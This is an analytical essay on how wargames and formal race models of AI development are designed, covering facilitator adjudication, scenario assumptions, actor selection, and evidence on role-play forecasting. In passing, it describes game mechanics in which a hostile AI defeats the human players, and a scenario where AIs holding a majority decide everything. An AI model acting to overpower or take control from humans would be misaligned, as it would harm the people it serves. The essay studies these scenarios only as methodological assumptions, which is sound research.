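Robert Levine made the classic case against crisis games in his 1964 exchange with Schelling and Jones, which appears in *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991). He had taken part in the games himself, according to RAND's 1964 memorandum.

Levine argued that games combine "ersatz history" with "ersatz people". Someone invents the events that lead from the present to the crisis, and the players are unlike the officials they represent. He thought the resulting biases made games a poor source even of hypotheses. This goes further than the usual concession that games can suggest ideas but can't confirm them.

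He also feared that playing through a scenario would make it seem probable when it was only plausible. Players remember the crisis they experienced, while the alternatives they didn't play remain abstract. The American player left the Singapore Agreement game with a vivid sense that what happened in a few minutes might destroy everyone, but had seen only one of very many possible paths.

Jones defended the invented history. He suggested starting a game with current news and adding only future equipment. He wrote that the Arab-Israeli conflict and the dispute between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus had lasted for years and would probably still be there in 1970, and both were. He claimed only that such scenarios were better than some other methods, such as refighting the last war.

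His method suits the politics of an AI game better than the technology. Today's newspapers cover Taiwan and the rivalry between the United States and China. But while military planners in 1964 had a fair idea of the equipment they would have in three or four years, experts disagree about what AI will be able to do that far ahead, so "tomorrow's equipment" is the most doubtful part of the scenario.

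Schelling's defence, that two teams with separate information can really misunderstand each other, depends less on the scenario, because one team's warning can confuse the other even when the crisis is invented. Levine's point about ersatz people still counts against this defence, since two American researchers may misread each other less often than an American and a Chinese official would. And once a misunderstanding leads to an attack, someone has to rule on whether the attack succeeds.

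### Two Cold War games with opposite results

RAND's rival Cold War games of the 1950s show how much can depend on a game's design. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), players of the mathematicians' game jointly managed 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities, and used nuclear weapons several times. In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, controlling a "synthetic Middle East", then occupied both. The social scientists' game relied on players' knowledge of history, politics and culture, and its players never used nuclear weapons.

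The article attributes the difference to realism. The social scientists' players felt the weight of their decisions, while the mathematicians' players dealt with abstract quantities. It acknowledges that nobody can be certain why the mathematicians' players used nuclear weapons so readily.

The mathematicians' rules suggest another explanation. Under their table of hydrogen-bomb damage, an attacker that had not yet been hit that year generally destroyed 50 per cent of the target's capital and 30 per cent of its population and armed forces. An attacker that had already been hit could destroy only 30 per cent of the capital and 15 per cent of the population and forces. The heaviest attacks did the same damage in either case. The designers' rules therefore often gave a player who thought war was likely a good reason to start it. The surviving records don't show whether the players reasoned this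 way.

Olaf Helmer, one of those designers, wanted experts to use their judgement in setting up the model and not during play. The social scientists objected that this only hid the judgement in the game's variables. The fixed rules in Intelligence Rising hide judgement in the same way, including the one that gives victory to a team three points ahead. But written rules have the advantage that anyone can read and criticise them later, as with the damage table after seventy years, whereas a facilitator's spoken ruling is usually not recorded.

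### Where assumptions enter a game about AI

Even a carefully considered scenario can mislead. In the early 1960s, the political scientist Richard Brody simulated the spread of nuclear weapons with students and a computer. DeLeon (1973) points out in *Scenario Designs*, a RAND report, that Brody's scenario had several countries acquire the weapons at the same time, which is not how it happened. Many scholars cited the simulation anyway. Brody later admitted the inaccuracy but said that the literature of the period had not distinguished between countries acquiring weapons together and one after another. He had not noticed the assumption, so he could hardly have warned his readers about it.

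The starting date is one of the first assumptions designers make in a game about AI. Avin and colleagues set their early games to start between 2020 and 2028, while "Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence. If governments need a year to negotiate a treaty and set up inspections, no group of players can do both in nine months. Someone who reads only the results may conclude that governments are bad at cooperating, when the starting date left them too little time.

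The speed of progress has a similar effect. Avin and colleagues chose a fast timeline partly because role-play is good at exploring large, uncertain changes and partly to make the game more engaging and dramatic. They also argued that preparing decision-makers was especially important if AI could transform society within decades. They tell players about this bias in every debrief. The designers deserve credit for the timeline's later accuracy, but they guessed it rather than learning it from the players.

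Designers also decide what the actors compete for. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they used research talent to represent the concentration of power because in 2019 they could see talent gathering at DeepMind. They now consider computing power a dominant factor. The core rules changed little over the 43 games in their study, so players in 2024 were still poaching researchers under rules based on a 2019 assumption.

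In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a dice roll determines the AI's values. Suppose a hostile AI defeats the humans in 80 per cent of games and a friendly one never does. If half of all rolls make the AI hostile, the humans will lose 40 per cent of games. If a quarter do, the humans will lose 20 per cent. The players' skill affects the 80 per cent, but the organisers choose what share of rolls make the AI hostile.

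The choice of actors adds more assumptions, because someone still has to decide what the absent actors do. In the games deLeon describes, the control team (the staff running the game) plays the absent countries and "Nature", meaning chance and everything else outside the players' control. When Sony and OpenAI continued their research outside the Singapore Agreement, the other players were responding to the facilitator's beliefs about those companies.

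In games about Cold War crises, the control team had a limited amount to invent. *Crisis Games and RAND* observes that these crises were often short and that the highest leaders made the decisions themselves, bypassing normal government procedures. A game that covers eight years of AI development also needs elections, recessions and scientific discoveries, and the facilitator has to supply most of them.

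### Four rulings in a row

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of actions in their unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model", or picture of how the world works. They tried to improve this picture by keeping up with research on AI and AI strategy. But even a well-informed facilitator must make estimates that nobody can check, and small differences in those estimates add up.

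Suppose the players' plan to pause AI development has four steps. Congress must approve the treaty, China must ratify it, inspectors must find a hidden data centre, and the company that owns it must obey an order to close it. One facilitator gives each step a 60 per cent chance of success if the previous steps have succeeded, and another gives each step 80 per cent. Both estimates are reasonable, and an expert would struggle to prove either wrong.

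| Facilitator's estimate for each step | Chance of a pause if dice decide each step | Chance of a pause if the likelier result always happens |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4% | 0% |
| 60% | 13% | 100% |
| 80% | 41% | 100% |

With dice, the pause is about three times as likely under the second facilitator (0.8⁴ against 0.6⁴). If the plan had eight steps, it would be about ten times as likely.

The last column is more worrying, because a facilitator without dice may let an action succeed whenever success seems more likely than failure. A plan whose steps each have a 60 per cent chance then always works, although its real chance is 13 per cent, and a plan whose steps each have a 45 per cent chance never works. Facilitators of the early Cambridge games used a random number generator only some of the time, so some of their stories may have come from a series of "probably" judgements that were each sensible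 but very unlikely to all be right.

The players still decide whether to attempt a pause. But if they always do, a hundred games will produce about 13 pauses under the first facilitator and about 41 under the second. Running more games would measure each facilitator's opinion more precisely without showing which was closer to the truth. Using several facilitators could help if they held different views and made their estimates separately. Intelligence Rising's facilitators recruited new ones through their professional networks, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit limited the group's diversity.

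### Millennium Challenge 2002

The best-known dispute about adjudication concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a large American exercise that combined computer simulation with real troops. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded Red, the opposing side. He attacked first, with missiles and small boats, and sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The exercise's directors restored the fleet and continued. They later restricted what Red could do, and Van Riper gave up his command, complaining that they had scripted an American victory.

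The military command that ran the exercise denied rigging it. Its defenders pointed out that thousands of troops had come to practise, and that ending after the first attack would have wasted the remaining time. This is a good reason to restore the ships, but the organisers cannot count the later American victory as evidence that their new ideas about warfare worked, because Red had already won under the original conditions. The first attack does not prove that a real one would succeed either, since a simulation determined how many missiles got through.

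Smaller games can put adjudicators under the same pressure. About half of the 43 games of Intelligence Rising were paid workshops. If one team found a way to win in the first hour, the facilitator would have an obvious reason to rule against it so that everyone could keep playing. There is no evidence that this happened, but the records are too sparse to rule it out.

### Other ways in which wargames fail

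*Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) reports discussions between CNA, an American defence research organisation, and the US Naval War College about how professional military games fail. It divides a game into its component parts. Hanson, a lieutenant colonel writing at the US Army's staff college, considers this kind of analysis an excellent guide for creating and evaluating games. Looking at each part is sensible because strength in one, such as a careful scenario, will not make up for bad rules or for players who misunderstand their roles.

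Problems can start with what organisers want from a game. DeLeon warns that if they want policy recommendations, the scenario has to predict the future accurately, which is too much to expect. He advises a more modest aim. Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier, who ran political games at RAND in the 1950s, said the games had not let them test strategies or forecast events with any real confidence. They found the games most useful for suggesting what to research next.

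Players can also make a game less realistic. Downes-Martin (2009), in *Wargame players don't know that they don't know*, argues that psychological biases and bureaucratic pressures affect how people design, play and analyse games. One such bias is that people who lack a skill often fail to notice that they lack it. An AI researcher playing a finance minister may therefore make an unrealistic decision with confidence, and other AI researchers in the room may not notice.

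The people around the game can also distort it. In *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, Downes-Martin warns that a game's director must manage three interested parties, from the design to the final report, or risk missing the sponsor's objectives. He also cites research suggesting that people find it very hard to return to intellectual work after a period in administrative leadership. This is a reason to be cautious about filling a game with senior people, who know how governments make decisions but may be out of practice at questioning the assumptions behind those decisions.

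### Replies to the sceptics

Defenders of games can fairly answer that written scenarios and formal models contain assumptions too. DeLeon cites Jay Forrester's computer model of urban decay, in which the ratio of taxes inside the city to taxes outside it helped determine whether people moved in. He also mentions an equation for national income in which Paul Samuelson assumed that two parameters had major effects. A forecast of AI progress also depends on its author's choices, so anyone who rejects games for this reason would have to reject the alternatives too.

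But a model's assumptions are usually easier to test than a game's. A critic of Forrester could change the tax ratio and run the program again with everything else the same. To test the Singapore Agreement game that way, a critic would need the same players with no memory of the first game, or enough new groups to average out the differences between people.

Designers can still vary the assumptions they know about. *Wargaming AGI Development* describes a military game in which each student team had $200 billion to invest. The designers had made the benefits of quantum computing so large that the American team spent a huge amount on a failed attempt to get it. A commenter doubted that the technology would threaten military communications that much. The post's author did not know the exact rule, but replied that designers of AI games should be able to vary this kind of assumption. If the designers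 halved the benefits and the American team still invested just as heavily, its decision would depend less on their guess. Varying assumptions would not have helped Brody, who had not noticed the one that needed changing.

Players can use the debrief to find assumptions like Brody's, and they objected to several rulings after the Singapore Agreement game. By the debrief, however, a ruling has already influenced everything that followed it, and players can challenge only what they recognise as doubtful. Facilitators could make the debrief more useful by writing down their estimate for each important action before they rule on it. A player who thought an estimate of 60 per cent should have been 80 could then calculate how much difference it made.

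Some evidence also suggests that games do more than repeat people's opinions. W. P. Davison, reflecting on the social scientists' Cold War game, wrote that players who had called for "bold, imaginative policies" in publications or the classroom usually became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. Davison was reporting an impression rather than a count, and the game's realistic design may have caused the caution. But the players did learn that they behaved differently in a simulated crisis from how they advised others to behave.

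### What more actors would change

Adding actors is most useful for reducing assumptions about parties that no one plays. If someone had played Brazil in "Optimal China", for example, the facilitator would have had one fewer country to imagine. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would probably be wise where possible.

Players with different backgrounds can also challenge the scenario itself. A player from a country the designers know only from the news might object to the whole starting situation.

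Adjudication is likely to get worse as more teams are added. In Intelligence Rising, four teams with two policy actions each require up to eight rulings a round from the facilitator, or 48 in a six-round game. Thirteen teams would require up to 156 over the same six rounds. A tired facilitator will rely more on first impressions, and the same bias can affect each additional ruling. Two adjudicators could separately estimate the chances that important actions succeed and then compare their estimates, but there is rarely time for this in a large game.

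The pressure to rescue a game also grows with its cost. The organisers of a three-person game can accept a surprise victory in the first round and start again the same day, but the directors of Millennium Challenge could not easily send thousands of troops home. A large game may also worsen the problem Levine feared, because more people leave with a vivid memory of the same invented crisis, and organisers can seldom afford a second run that might end differently.

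Adding actors to a game does not by itself change the starting date, the speed of AI progress or the odds that an AI is hostile. If a game begins nine months before superintelligence, 40 players have as little time to build an inspection system as 12 would.

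## When an added actor changes the outcome

Each added actor takes up some of the facilitator's time, so it helps to estimate beforehand whether the actor could change anything. An actor is marginal if removing it would leave the outcome about as likely as before, and pivotal if its choice decides the outcome, given what the others do. The same actor can be marginal for one question and pivotal for another. For example, a small AI company may have almost no chance of winning a race but still make the leaders go faster.

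Simple models of a contest, a coalition and an agreement help to separate these cases.

### A contest for a prize

Suppose several actors compete for a prize worth 1, such as control of the first AGI. An actor buys *x* units of research effort at a cost of *c* per unit. It wins with probability *x*/*X*, where *X* is the total effort of all the actors. A weaker actor has a higher *c*, perhaps because its chips are worse.

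Each actor adds effort until another unit would cost more than it brings in. At that point, its chance of winning is 1 − *cX*. The chances of all *n* competitors must add up to 1, so *X* equals *n* − 1 divided by the sum of their costs.

Two rivals with a cost of 1 each therefore exert a total effort of 0.50, and each wins half the time. A third actor competes only if its cost is below 2, since otherwise 1 − *cX* would be zero or less. If its cost is 1.5, total effort rises to 0.57 and the third actor wins one time in seven. The original rivals each win three times in seven, and their expected gain falls from 0.25 to 0.18 each.

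The two leaders are equal with or without the newcomer, so a designer who only wants to know which of them is stronger could leave it out. But if more effort brings AGI sooner and leaves less time for safety work, the 14 per cent increase in total effort matters even when the newcomer loses. An actor with a cost of 1.9 would be much easier to ignore, because it would win about one time in 40 and raise total effort by less than 3 per cent.

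The contest leaves out disasters caused by research, attacks between actors, and agreements to stop. The actors also can't form alliances, so a weak actor can't offer its support to one of the leaders in return for something.

### A coalition that needs a majority

Suppose instead that the actors hold 100 units of some resource between them, and any group with at least 51 can impose its decision. The Banzhaf index measures each actor's power. To calculate it, one counts, for each actor, the winning groups that would lose if that actor left. An actor's index is its count divided by the sum of all the actors' counts.

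| Shares | Groups that can win | Power of each actor |
|---|---|---|
| 55, 30, 15 | Any group with the 55 | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| 50, 49, 1 | The 50 with at least one other | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 40, 35, 25 | Any two, or all three | 33% each |

The actor with 49 units has no more power than the actor with 1, because each can affect the outcome only by joining the actor with 50. An actor's power can also change while its own share stays the same. If a majority of AIs could have decided everything in "Optimal China", the other factions would have lost all their power when OpenAI's share passed half, whatever they did.

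The results depend heavily on the threshold. With shares of 55, 30 and 15, the largest actor can pass a plan alone at a threshold of 51. At 67 it needs a partner, and either of the others will do. At 80 it needs the actor with 30, and the actor with 15 is powerless again, as it was at 51. A facilitator who sets how much support a plan needs therefore also determines which actors can affect the outcome.

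The index treats every possible group as equally likely, although the United States and China might never join forces. If the actors with shares of 50 and 49 would never join forces, the actor with 1 decides whether the larger one wins or there is a deadlock. A single set of shares also can't represent a world in which one actor has the most chips and another has the largest army.

Leaving out third parties removes this kind of bargaining. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of interactions between two primary actors, the United States and China. Such a model can help researchers study how the two respond to each other, but not whether a third country could change the outcome.

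### An agreement that needs everyone

A pause in AI development may fail if even one capable developer breaks it. If each developer complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all of them comply is 90 per cent with two developers, 60 per cent with ten and 36 per cent with twenty.

Lengthening a pause lowers the chance that everyone complies, just as adding actors does. If two developers each have a 95 per cent chance of complying in any given year, the chance that both comply for ten years is also 36 per cent. A long pause can therefore be fragile even in a game with very few actors.

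Adding an unreliable developer to a treaty lowers the chance of success much more than adding a reliable one. An eleventh developer that complies 95 per cent of the time reduces the chance from 60 to 57 per cent. If the eleventh complies only half the time, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Leaving the unreliable developer out of the treaty would not help, as the American players found when outside companies continued their research after the Singapore Agreement.

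The assumption of independence may be too pessimistic. If the same inspectors watch everyone and the developers all comply or all cheat together, the agreement holds 95 per cent of the time, however many developers there are. The calculation also leaves out punishment and treats every violation as fatal. The other parties might catch a violation early enough to stop it, or a developer might cheat and still fail to build anything dangerous.

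### Adding teams to an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by being less careful. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.8, its AI is safe with probability 0.8 and causes a disaster otherwise.

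A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. If *e* is 0, the teams do not care who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no team would gain by changing only its own safety level. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, then with *n* teams each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is more than 1. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, two teams both choose complete safety. Adding a third team lowers every team's safety level to two-thirds, which creates a one-in-three chance of disaster.

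Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. They can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot (high *μ*). Only low-capability teams then take risks, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams. But this exception is small, since at this level of enmity five teams are safer than two only when *μ* is above about 3.8, where the risk is already down to about 5 per cent.

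The model gives less support for including weak actors than it first appears to, because each added team is on average as capable as the others. When capabilities are public, the winner's safety level depends only on its lead over the second-place team. Suppose the lead is 0.4 and *e* is 0.5, so the winner chooses a safety level of 0.8. A new team only 0.1 behind the leader would reduce the safety level to 0.2, raising the chance of disaster from 20 to 80 per cent. A new team in third place would not affect the winner's safety level or the chance of disaster.

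A new team may not even benefit from joining. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and adds a formula for each team's expected payoff. With *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 and no information about capabilities, two teams can each expect 0.75. An outsider with the same enmity can expect 0.5, the value of a rival's safe AI. If it joins, each of the three can expect only 0.44. The leaders might therefore persuade it to stay out, and a designer who omits it assumes that they succeed. The outsider would be much harder to persuade if it thought a rival's victory was as bad as a disaster, because it would gain nothing by staying out.

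### How later models change the result

An added actor may bring its own resources or take them from others. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) assume that firms share a fixed pool of resources and that each divides its share between speed and safety. In this model, splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed and increases the risk. The paper also finds that merging firms or adding a cautious public developer can sometimes improve welfare. The effect of another developer therefore depends partly on its aims.

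In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), each laboratory instead keeps its own computing power as others join. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Every laboratory gains from reaching the end of that period earlier, but a catastrophe at one destroys what all of them stood to gain.

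| Competing laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Adding a third laboratory raises the risk much more than adding a fourth. Adding a fifth makes no difference, because the laboratories are already racing as fast as the model allows. In this version, Gan assumes that the industry's total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, so the increase in risk comes entirely from faster racing. If each laboratory instead adds its own danger, they may race less hard as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, up to five laboratories.

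These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of competition so that three laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research. The result for three laboratories is therefore an assumption, and the results for two and four depend on it.

The number of laboratories also affects how rivals respond when one slows down slightly. According to Gan, rivals slow down too if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each laboratory keeps without winning it, where *N* is the number of laboratories. In Gan's main case, the prize is worth three times that value. The threshold is 0 with two laboratories, so the rival slows down. It is 3 with three laboratories, so the rivals do not change their speed, and 8 with four, so they speed up. A game with two companies could therefore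 make voluntary restraint look much more promising than it would be with four.

Other researchers change the structure of the race. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams complete many rounds of development and choose in each whether to follow safety precautions. In the basic version, only the teams that ignore precautions suffer the consequences, so a reckless newcomer mainly endangers itself. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) examines how the results depend on who competes with whom. This matters because a new company may compete directly with only one of the existing leaders and put little pressure on the others.

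### Conditions for including an actor

A newcomer can matter when the leaders are nearly equal. In the coalition with shares of 50, 49 and 1, the smallest actor has power only because neither leader can win alone. Near-equal leaders also leave more room for a third competitor, which can compete only if its cost is below the sum of theirs. A third actor with a cost of 1.5 will compete against two rivals with costs of 1 each, but it will stay out if one of them reduces its cost to 0.4, because the sum is then 1.4. But a weak actor needs something to offer a leader, such as the data centre that SpaceXAI agreed to rent to Anthropic.

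An actor can also control a chokepoint, something the others need and can't replace in time. Suppose the smallest actor in the coalition with shares of 40, 35 and 25 makes the chips, and no group can win without it. Its power rises from 33 to 60 per cent, while the other two fall to 20 per cent each. Taiwan came close to this position in "Optimal China" after missiles had destroyed many data centres. A large stockpile or a second supplier would weaken such an actor's position, so the designer needs to know how long the others could manage without it.

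A requirement for unanimity gives power to any actor whose refusal would defeat the purpose of the agreement. A country that cannot build advanced AI can refuse to sign a pause without endangering the pause. Its refusal becomes much more serious if it allows a foreign company to move a data centre there. The designer should therefore consider what a refusal would allow to happen, and not only how many actors sign.

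Choosing actors by their strength on the first day is risky because weaker actors can catch up. An actor with a cost of 2.2 will not compete against two rivals with a cost of 1 each, but it will if it copies their methods and brings its cost down to 1.5, as it might during a long pause. Being behind may also affect how careful an actor is. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the result of an experiment on this question.

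An actor that builds no AI, such as an inspector, journalist or spy, could change the outcome by giving the teams information about each other. In the race with five teams and *μ* = 4, the chance of disaster rises from 4 to 27 per cent when every team learns how capable the others are. With *μ* = 1, the same information reduces the chance from 72 to 67 per cent, so a designer cannot assume in advance whether openness will raise or lower the risk.

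The effect also depends on what kind of information the actor reveals. Armstrong and colleagues consider information about how capable each team is. Gan considers a case in which every laboratory immediately publishes its research findings, so none can get ahead and all slow down to the pace they would choose together. A player who leaks a rival's progress report may therefore have the opposite effect from one who leaks the rival's methods.

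A split inside a leading actor can give power to someone outside it. With shares of 55, 30 and 15, the largest actor decides everything. Suppose that actor consists of a government with 30 and a company with 25, and they stop cooperating. Any two of the three largest actors can now win together, so the outsider with 30 is as powerful as the government or the company. The actor with 15 still can't turn a losing group into a winning one. A designer who expects such a split should give the government and the company separate players, even if both are American, and may then need to add some outsiders but not others.

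### Japan in the CSIS games about Taiwan

Actual wargames are a better test of these conditions when the organisers have varied an actor's choices. Past crises over Taiwan were almost always between China, Taiwan and the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations expects a future one to involve more actors, most obviously Japan and the Philippines. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, used 24 games about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 to examine what Japan could change.

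In *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), Japan could affect the war by letting American aircraft fly from US bases in Japan or by fighting China itself. In the standard scenario, Japan allowed the flights from the start but fought only if China attacked Japanese territory, including the bases. China lost quickly in two of the three runs of this scenario and was heading for defeat in the third.

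Cancian and colleagues call Japan the "linchpin" because American fighter aircraft had no good alternative to its bases. Guam is further away, so aircraft based there would spend hours flying to Taiwan and back and have less time to fight, and Chinese missiles generally crippled its airfield. Japan therefore mattered because it controlled access to the bases, not only because of the size of its armed forces. Cancian and colleagues thought that one or two small British or French aircraft carriers, together with some submarines, would be useful but would arrive late and not be decisive.

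The Japan Times (2023) reported that a US-led coalition would most likely defeat an invasion, but only with Japan's support. The evidence that Japan's support is necessary is weaker than this suggests, because the scenario in which Japan stayed completely neutral and China won, called Ragnarok, also took American bombers out of the war. Cancian and colleagues designed it to find out what China would need to win, so they changed both conditions at once. They acknowledge that the bombers could in theory still have been decisive without the Japanese bases.

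The two changes were also connected, because without fighter escorts from Japan the bombers would be more vulnerable to Chinese aircraft with very long-range missiles. Japanese neutrality could therefore help remove the bombers, but only if China had such missiles and could use them successfully. The games suggest that the bases matter greatly, but they do not establish whether China would win if Japan alone changed its policy.

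These games also show that a pivotal actor does not always need a player. The organisers set the Japanese government's decision themselves and changed it between runs. They considered letting experts discuss the decision or rolling dice, but wanted to control the political conditions so that they could examine a range of them. This was sensible for a study of military operations. The United States can learn from it what it stands to lose if Japan refuses, but not how likely a refusal is or what might prevent one.

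When Japan entered the war, its forces acted as American players wanted. Cancian and colleagues warn that a real Japanese government might keep more of its forces at home. They were running separate games in Japan to learn more about its decisions.

A player who knew Japanese politics might also have added a possibility that the scenarios left out. While researching the games, Cancian and colleagues found that Japan and the United States interpret their agreement differently. Many Japanese officials think the United States needs permission to fly combat missions from Japan for any purpose other than defending Japan, while American officials tended to think they only had to inform the Japanese government. In the scenarios, Japan either allowed the use of the bases from the start or refused it throughout. The player might have had Japan argue for a week before giving permission. That could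 have helped China, which landed more troops in the games when the United States delayed.

Sometimes the other side's choices determine how much an actor matters. Chinese players usually attacked the bases in Japan, often after waiting for American aircraft to gather there. Under the standard rules, the attack brought Japan into the war. China still did better when it attacked the bases than when it did not, at least militarily. CSIS's *Report Launch* for its later games about a blockade of Taiwan places Chinese attacks on these bases in a scenario of wider war. Japan might therefore have less reason to fight in a more limited blockade.

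The organisers assumed that Taiwan would resist because they thought a decision to surrender could not be usefully wargamed. Taiwan's forces were in every run, but its government could not choose whether to surrender. That was its most important choice, and it could have settled the whole war. Adding an actor is therefore not enough if the rules take away the decision that makes it pivotal.

### Acting and deciding in 2026

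On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the accord commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, each laboratory therefore gains as much by speeding up as it did before, so the accord does not slow the race.

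Games of AI development often have no player for Nvidia, whose chips may give it the power to slow development. But Nvidia doesn't use that power by signing an accord that sets no limit on speed. The accord would do just as little to slow development without Nvidia, so the company's signature is not evidence that it was a pivotal actor.

The signatories include no US states, testing contractors or employee groups, and games often leave these out too. A new state law, a contractor's critical test report or an employee protest may attract attention, but it changes the outcome only if it leads a company or government to act differently.

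A testing contractor's influence depends on what happens after it finds a problem. Under an accord without penalties, a company can receive a bad report and carry on. If the company can also choose another contractor next time, the first one probably has little influence. Assessors have a much stronger position in the AI Futures Project's worked example, where they independently estimate each company's risk and the government limits how much risk a company may take, so an assessor's estimate could stop a project. Gan reports that the chance of catastrophe in that example falls from 75 to about 40 per cent, though both figures are judgements. A designer should assign a player to the contractor if its estimates could stop a project, and could leave the role to the facilitator if its reports are only advice.

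Audits might still reduce the danger even if they don't slow the race. When Gan makes all three laboratories use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, even though the laboratories also race harder. An auditor who could enforce that increase would matter a great deal for safety. An audit that only checks whether a company has the right documents would probably not have the same effect.

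Employees matter most when a company cannot easily replace them. Suppose two competing companies each have a cost of 1, and a strike raises one company's cost to 1.5. That company's chance of winning the contest falls from 50 to 40 per cent, and the two companies' total effort falls by a fifth. If a few employees resigned and the company could replace them within weeks, its cost would barely change. The same few people could be pivotal if they controlled the company's computers or could reveal its research, because their influence would then come from a chokepoint or from information.

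State governments can affect the speed of a race without deciding who wins it. If a state law raises both leading companies' costs from 1 to 1.25, each still wins half the time, but total effort falls from 0.50 to 0.40. This assumes that the companies can't avoid the law by moving and that the federal government doesn't override it. The law can also bring in another competitor. An actor with a cost of 2.2 that the law doesn't cover, such as a foreign company, would have stayed out before the law but would now compete. It would win about 6 per cent of the time and raise total effort from 0.40 to 0.43. A game about such a law would therefore need at least one company that the law doesn't cover, even if that company had been too weak to matter before.

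## Whether role-play predicts what real actors do

Adding a player for Japan or a testing contractor makes a game better at predicting events only if that player decides roughly as the real party would. Most of the evidence on whether role-players do this comes from two forecasting researchers, Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong. They disguised real conflicts and compared several ways of forecasting the outcomes.

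### Forecasting disguised conflicts

One conflict was a strike by nurses, whose managers had offered them a much smaller pay rise than intensive-care nurses and junior doctors had received. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, formed 22 groups of five people, mostly students. In each group, two people played managers, two played union negotiators and one played a mediator. They read their roles and then a description of the dispute, which one of the real negotiators had judged fair and accurate. They then bargained in character, usually for up to an hour. If the two sides had not agreed after 30 minutes, they had to accept the mediator, a rule based on the employment law of the time. Afterwards, each player chose from a short list the decision that matched the group's result. In 18 of the 22 groups, that decision was the one the real parties had made.

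Green calls this method simulated interaction. Other people read the same material and picked from the same list without acting anything out. Some were students using their own judgement. Others were game theorists, who study strategic choice mathematically and could use any approach they liked. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, brought together the results for eight conflicts:

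| Conflict | Guessing at random | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand public money | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players want a share of revenue | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Manufacturer proposes selling through supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company attempts a takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers disagree about a steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
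| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The averages come from 354 forecasts by students, 101 forecasts by 23 game theorists, and 105 role-plays. Some of the individual figures are weak evidence. For example, only ten groups played the takeover, and guessing would produce at least four correct answers out of ten about 22 per cent of the time. But role-play beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen by chance once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good.

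Few people expected this result. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate each method would be. Their median guess was 50 per cent for game theorists and 40 per cent for role-play by novices.

Using the most common result from several role-plays improved accuracy further. That result was right in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. Armstrong recommends about ten sessions, half using one description of the situation and half using another, with more if the results differ greatly. A single run of an AI game, however long and carefully prepared, counts as one session.

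A role-play forecast can be wrong and still give a useful warning. *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (Armstrong, 2002) reports forecasts for a royalties dispute between the International Institute of Forecasters and the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgement put the chance that their contract would end at 12 per cent, while role-play put it at 42 per cent. Both methods favoured an agreement, but the contract ended. The role-play figure would have given a negotiator much more reason to prepare for that outcome.

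### Why imagining the other side falls short

Diplomats and generals are often advised to consider how their opponent sees a conflict. Green and Armstrong call this "role thinking" and tested it on nine conflicts in *Role Thinking* (2011). After considering how each party would see the situation, 27 naval postgraduates made 101 forecasts, and 31 per cent were correct. For a group of 103 second-year students, the figure was 33 per cent. Guessing would have been correct 28 per cent of the time, and groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were correct 60 per cent of the time.

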